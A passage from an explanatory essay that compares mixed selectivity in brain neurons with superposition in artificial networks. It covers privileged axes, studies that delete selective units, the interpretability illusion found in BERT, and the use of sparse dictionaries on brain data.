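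The features also differ in how often they occur together. In the theory of superposition, features can share dimensions with few errors because they are rarely active together. Direction and depth are nearly always present at once, because everything that moves is at some distance from the viewer. If the features are instead taken to be particular values, such as "rightward" and "near", each is rare at any one place in the visual field. But an MT neuron that prefers rightward motion and near disparities fires most when the two coincide, whereas in superposition such coincidences cause errors.

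However, the relatedness of a neuron's features distinguishes MT neurons from polysemantic ones better than it distinguishes brains from networks. Mante and colleagues recorded prefrontal neurons that mixed motion with colour, even though the monkeys had to report one and ignore the other. Some neurons in the human medial temporal lobe responded to several celebrities who didn't look alike and had no association that the researchers could measure.

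"Unrelated" is also a human judgement, and a network might group dog noses with metal poles for a reason nobody has noticed. A less subjective test would be to check whether later units use the combination or have to separate the features again. Researchers can look for this in a network's weights, but they rarely know the equivalent connections in a brain.

### More readouts or fewer dimensions

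The usual explanations for mixing point in opposite directions. Neuroscientists such as Fusi argue that nonlinear mixing spreads a few variables over many dimensions, as in Rigotti and colleagues' prefrontal recordings, so that a simple readout can compute more functions. Superposition instead fits many features into few dimensions. Two yes-or-no variables can take up three dimensions in the first case and only one in the second. The two accounts therefore lead to different predictions:

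| Test | Mixing saves dimensions | Mixing adds readouts |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the number of features with the number of dimensions | More features than dimensions | More dimensions than variables |
| See which features share neurons | Features that rarely occur together | Features that some task combines |
| Present two features together | Roughly the sum of the separate responses, with less accurate readouts | A response that the separate ones do not predict |
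| Add more neurons and train again | Less mixing | About as much mixing |

For the first test, Shi and colleagues define a "packing degree", the number of features that a given type of readout can recover per dimension. A value above 1 means the features outnumber the dimensions. Rigotti and colleagues' task had only three variables, while the neural activity had up to 24 dimensions. But the researchers chose those variables, and the same neurons might carry hundreds of others that stayed constant during the experiment. A low feature count in a brain is therefore weak evidence against superposition.

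The third test also needs care, because functions such as the ReLU can make a response differ from the sum of its parts even in a network that uses superposition. The last test is probably the most direct, but while researchers can easily train a wider network, they can't enlarge a monkey's prefrontal cortex.

Mixing might also protect information against noise, as Marshall and Kirchner argue. They looked for signs of this by finding the directions along which a layer's activity varies most and ranking them. The variance along the k-th direction often falls roughly in proportion to

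k^α,

where α is negative. If α is −1, the tenth direction has a tenth of the variance of the first. If α is −0.7, it has about a fifth. A steeper fall means that the activity keeps to fewer of its possible patterns, so the code is more redundant.

In an image network trained without dropout, α was slightly below −1 in the early layers, above −1 in the middle layers and below −1 at the end. In a language model, it stayed above −1 throughout. Marshall and Kirchner contrast these results with recordings from the visual cortex of mice and macaques, where α is consistently below −1. In the much smaller brain of the zebrafish, it is about −0.7. When they trained the image network with a dropout rate of 20 per cent, α stayed very close to −1, as in the mouse and macaque.

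This suggests that the mammalian visual cortex gives up some capacity in return for a more robust code, which makes sense if its neurons are noisy. But *Why all roads don’t lead to Rome* (2025) describes it as an open question whether such patterns of variance are universal or depend on the system's task, so the contrast might come from the tasks the networks were trained on. The value of α also does not show which features share neurons, so it can help distinguish dense codes from redundant ones but cannot show whether mixing exists to add readouts.

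### Whether single-neuron axes are special

If only the geometry of a population's activity matters, it shouldn't matter which directions line up with single neurons. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) calls this the "arbitrary basis" hypothesis. This hypothesis predicts that networks trained from different random weights will learn similar geometries, but with the axes rotated at random. The rival "convergent basis" hypothesis predicts that the networks will also develop neurons with similar tuning.

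One way to compare two networks of equal size is to pair each neuron in the first with a neuron in the second, choosing the pairing that gives the highest average correlation between their responses. If the neurons in both networks have the same tuning, this average is 1. Suppose instead that the first network has one neuron for X and another for Y, where X and Y are independent and have equal variance, and the second has one neuron for X + Y and another for X − Y. The two networks carry the same information in the same geometry, but the best pairing gives an average correlation of only 1/√2, or about 0.71.

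The study found scores above chance for image networks that differed in their starting weights, architecture or training data. Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) extended this kind of comparison to recordings from several brain systems in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*. They found that the axes were consistent between individuals, and between brains and networks trained on the same kind of input, such as images. In their analysis, these axes needed fewer active neurons and less wiring to later stages, and led to better generalization under realistic biological constraints.

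*Contravariance Theory* (2026) offers a mathematical reason for such agreement. It considers two networks that solve a hard enough task with few enough resources, and defines both conditions precisely. If a linear transformation can turn one network's activity into the other's in adjacent layers, the networks' single-unit axes must match too. An example with the ReLU helps show why rotated networks are not interchangeable. The ReLU turns the point (1, −1) into (1, 0), which is 1 unit from zero. If the point is first rotated by 45 degrees to (1.41, 0), the ReLU leaves it there, 1.41 units from zero. No later rotation can undo this difference, because rotation doesn't change a point's distance from zero. But the theorem requires networks with few spare resources, so it may not apply to large networks or to the cortex.

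These findings count against a strong population view in which the tuning of single neurons is an accident. They give only limited support to the one-feature view, because a neuron's axis can be special even if it combines several features. For example, if MT neurons in every macaque combine direction with disparity in similar ways, their axes will match across animals even though each neuron mixes two features.

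The agreement between axes is also far from complete, because networks can learn the same features and still mix them differently. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, trained pairs of small networks to store 64 sparse features in 8, 16 or 32 neurons. The networks in each pair differed only in their random starting weights. They compared how the two networks distributed the features that both had learned. For almost every neuron, the correlation with the most similar neuron in the other network was below 0.5.

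### Deleting selective units

Researchers have far better access to networks than to brains. They can record every artificial neuron and change them one at a time, whereas an electrode in MT samples a few neurons and stimulates many at once. He and colleagues add that a biological neuron can respond differently in identical experiments, and that its role can change between situations. It also has internal chemistry with no counterpart in an artificial neuron's weighted sum. When a brain experiment gives an ambiguous result, the same kind of experiment in a network can sometimes show what went wrong.

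The stimulation experiments in MT raised the question of whether a neuron's tuning predicts its effect on behaviour. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, asked a similar question about networks that classify images. They measured each unit's preference for one class, such as cats, with the index

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest),

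where μ_max is the unit's average activity for its preferred class and μ_rest is its average for all the others. A unit that averages 3 for cats and 1 for everything else scores 0.5. They then deleted units by fixing their activity at zero and measured how much the network's error increased.

Selective units were no more important than others. In a network trained on handwritten digits, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from deleting it was only 0.095. In one trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it was −0.428, so deleting the more selective units tended to do less harm. The negative correlation came mostly from the early layers, and there was no correlation in the later ones. In a larger network trained on the ImageNet photographs, there was also no sign that selective units mattered more.

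Morcos and colleagues acknowledge that they measured selectivity for classes, not for features in general. A unit that detects wheels would help identify cars, buses and bicycles, so it could be selective for wheels without strongly preferring any one class.

Several studies tried to replicate or extend these results, and their findings conflict. *Selectivity considered harmful* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020), which reviews this work, reports that Amjad and colleagues confirmed the result in 2018 when they deleted single units, but found evidence that selectivity helps when they deleted many units together. Deleting one unit has little effect if others do the same job. Also in 2018, Zhou and colleagues found that deleting a selective unit lowered accuracy for particular classes, though not always the class the unit preferred. Accuracy for other classes often rose, which hid the damage in the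 overall score. Ukita found that units selective for the orientation of edges mattered more than unselective ones.

Leavitt and Morcos saw a deeper problem with deletion. It removes a unit from a network that learned to work with that unit in place, so it cannot show whether the network needed to develop selective units at all. They therefore changed the training itself, using

loss = classification error − α × average selectivity.

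Here α is a setting chosen by the researchers. A negative α penalizes selectivity during training, and a positive one rewards it.

Penalizing selectivity raised the accuracy of one network, ResNet18, by over 2 per cent on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. In another network, trained on CIFAR-10, cutting average selectivity by a factor of about 2.5 did not affect accuracy, and cutting it by a factor of about 20, almost to zero, lowered accuracy by only about 2 per cent. Rewarding selectivity made every network perform worse. The researchers also searched for selective combinations of units, in case the networks had moved their selectivity to slanted directions in activity space, and found that selectivity had fallen there too.

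Image networks can therefore work without units that prefer single classes. This fits Fusi and colleagues' argument that specialised neurons are unnecessary if a readout can combine mixed ones. Later work shows that tuning can still matter. In *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025) trained 180 networks on CIFAR-10 while pushing the axes of one layer either towards or away from those of a reference network. For every layer, the networks pushed towards the reference classified images more accurately than those pushed away (p < 10⁻⁴), and the gap was wider in deeper layers.

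The two results are compatible, because an axis can be useful without separating one class from the rest. Srivastava and colleagues suggest that the ReLU makes some axes better than others. But their measure of alignment reflects the geometry of the whole population as well as the tuning of single neurons. Some of the advantage might therefore arise because copying the geometry of a network that already performs well helps performance, or because having to avoid that geometry hurts it.

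### Labels based on the strongest stimuli

Researchers in both fields often label a unit by finding the stimuli that activate it most and looking for a common pattern. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* that this method can be badly misleading. In their test of BERT, people found patterns about as often for random directions as for neurons. The test used 624,712 sentences from four collections of text, and BERT's final layer summarises each sentence in 768 numbers. For each neuron or direction, the researchers selected the ten sentences from one collection that activated it most. Two people then looked for a pattern in each set without knowing whether it came from a neuron, a random direction or a random draw of sentences.

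The patterns were also about equally strong, covering an average of 6.8 of the ten sentences for neurons and 6.9 for random directions. So a convincing set of examples for a neuron is no evidence that the neuron's own axis is special.

A neuron's label also depended on which collection of text the sentences came from. Among questions from the website Quora, those that most activated neuron 221 were about the meanings of songs. In Wikipedia, the same neuron seemed to respond to historical events or to sentences that open with a date. In novels, the sentences that most activated it described people taking out objects such as a business card or a walkie-talkie. The researchers found an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron across the four collections.

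Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to how sentences are arranged in BERT's activity space. Sentences with similar content lie close together, so the ones farthest along almost any direction are likely to be neighbours and share a topic. Each collection of sentences also occupies its own region of the space, so a different group of neighbours lies farthest along the same direction in each collection.

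The final layer of BERT may be a poor place to look for meaningful neurons, because its activity is not the direct output of a function such as the ReLU and its axes may be arbitrary. Neurons in other layers might compare better with random directions. But the general problem also applies to brains, where experimenters can show far fewer stimuli. A neuron that responds to seven photographs of one actress in a set of 87 pictures could, like neuron 221, seem to have a different meaning with another set.

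Weak responses can be informative too. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* describes neurons in area V4 whose firing changes gradually along an axis from the images that activate them least to those that activate them most. A label based only on the most activating images describes one end of this axis. The study compares these neurons with the face neurons that Chang and Tsao recorded, which represent faces along about 50 shared axes. Each face neuron's response is approximately a weighted sum of a face's positions on those axes.

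Suppose a neuron's response is 2x + y, where x and y are a face's positions on two axes. It responds equally to a face at (3, 0) and to a very different face at (1, 4), since both give 6. An experimenter who showed only faces like the first would give the neuron a label that doesn't fit the second. To find the weights, the experimenter needs responses to faces spread over the whole space, including those that barely activate the neuron.

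### Sparse dictionaries and brain data

If mixing in brains resembles superposition, the sparse dictionaries that researchers use on networks should help to make sense of neural activity. Longon and colleagues tested part of this idea. They first showed that mixing can make two networks look less alike than they are. If each neuron in one network represents a single feature and each neuron in another mixes n features equally, the correlation between the best-matched neurons is

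1/√n,

which is 0.58 for three features. If neurons in both networks mix pairs of features, but the pairs overlap in only one feature, the correlation is 0.5.

They then trained a sparse autoencoder on each small network. In the pairs with 16 and 32 neurons, the latents of the two networks matched much better than the neurons had, and the score for 32 neurons approached 1. In the pair with eight neurons, the score fell, perhaps because the two networks had learned different features. Larger networks trained on ImageNet also matched better in their deep layers when the researchers compared latents instead of neurons.

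The researchers compared networks with brains using the Natural Scenes Dataset, a large collection of fMRI scans of people looking at photographs. A common way to make this comparison is to predict the signal at each point in the scan from a weighted sum of the network's neurons. Predictions improved when the researchers used latents instead of neurons. This can happen because a dictionary with one latent for each feature can separate two features that share a dimension, which a linear readout of the neurons cannot fully do. If a brain signal depends on only one of the two features, that feature's latent predicts the signal better than the neurons do.

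This is evidence that the human visual system represents some of the features that networks hold in superposition. The researchers fitted the dictionaries only to the networks, so the result is not evidence that the brain uses superposition too. fMRI is also too coarse to show which features any one neuron mixes.

A better prediction may also depend on only some of the features. *Representation Biases* reports that networks represent some features more strongly than others because of how complex the features are, how common they are in the training data or where they come in a sequence. A measure that compares two networks, or a network with a brain, could be dominated by the strongly represented features and miss a weakly represented one that matters just as much for the task.

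A more direct test would fit a dictionary to recordings from many single neurons. According to He and colleagues, neuroscientists usually look for fewer underlying factors than neurons, but could drop this assumption. The practical obstacles are larger. Longon and colleagues' theory guarantees that a suitable method can recover the features only if few are active at once and the recorded units mix them in sufficiently different ways. A small sample of neurons may not meet the second condition, and noise makes recovery harder.

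Researchers would also have much less data from a brain than from a network. Bricken and colleagues trained their dictionaries on eight billion samples of a network's activity, and showing an animal that many stimuli at one per second would take about 250 years. A dictionary for the brain might need far fewer samples, but it could still split or merge features, as dictionaries for networks do. A latent would also be much harder to check in a brain, because neuroscientists would have to change the activity of many scattered neurons by the right amounts at once.
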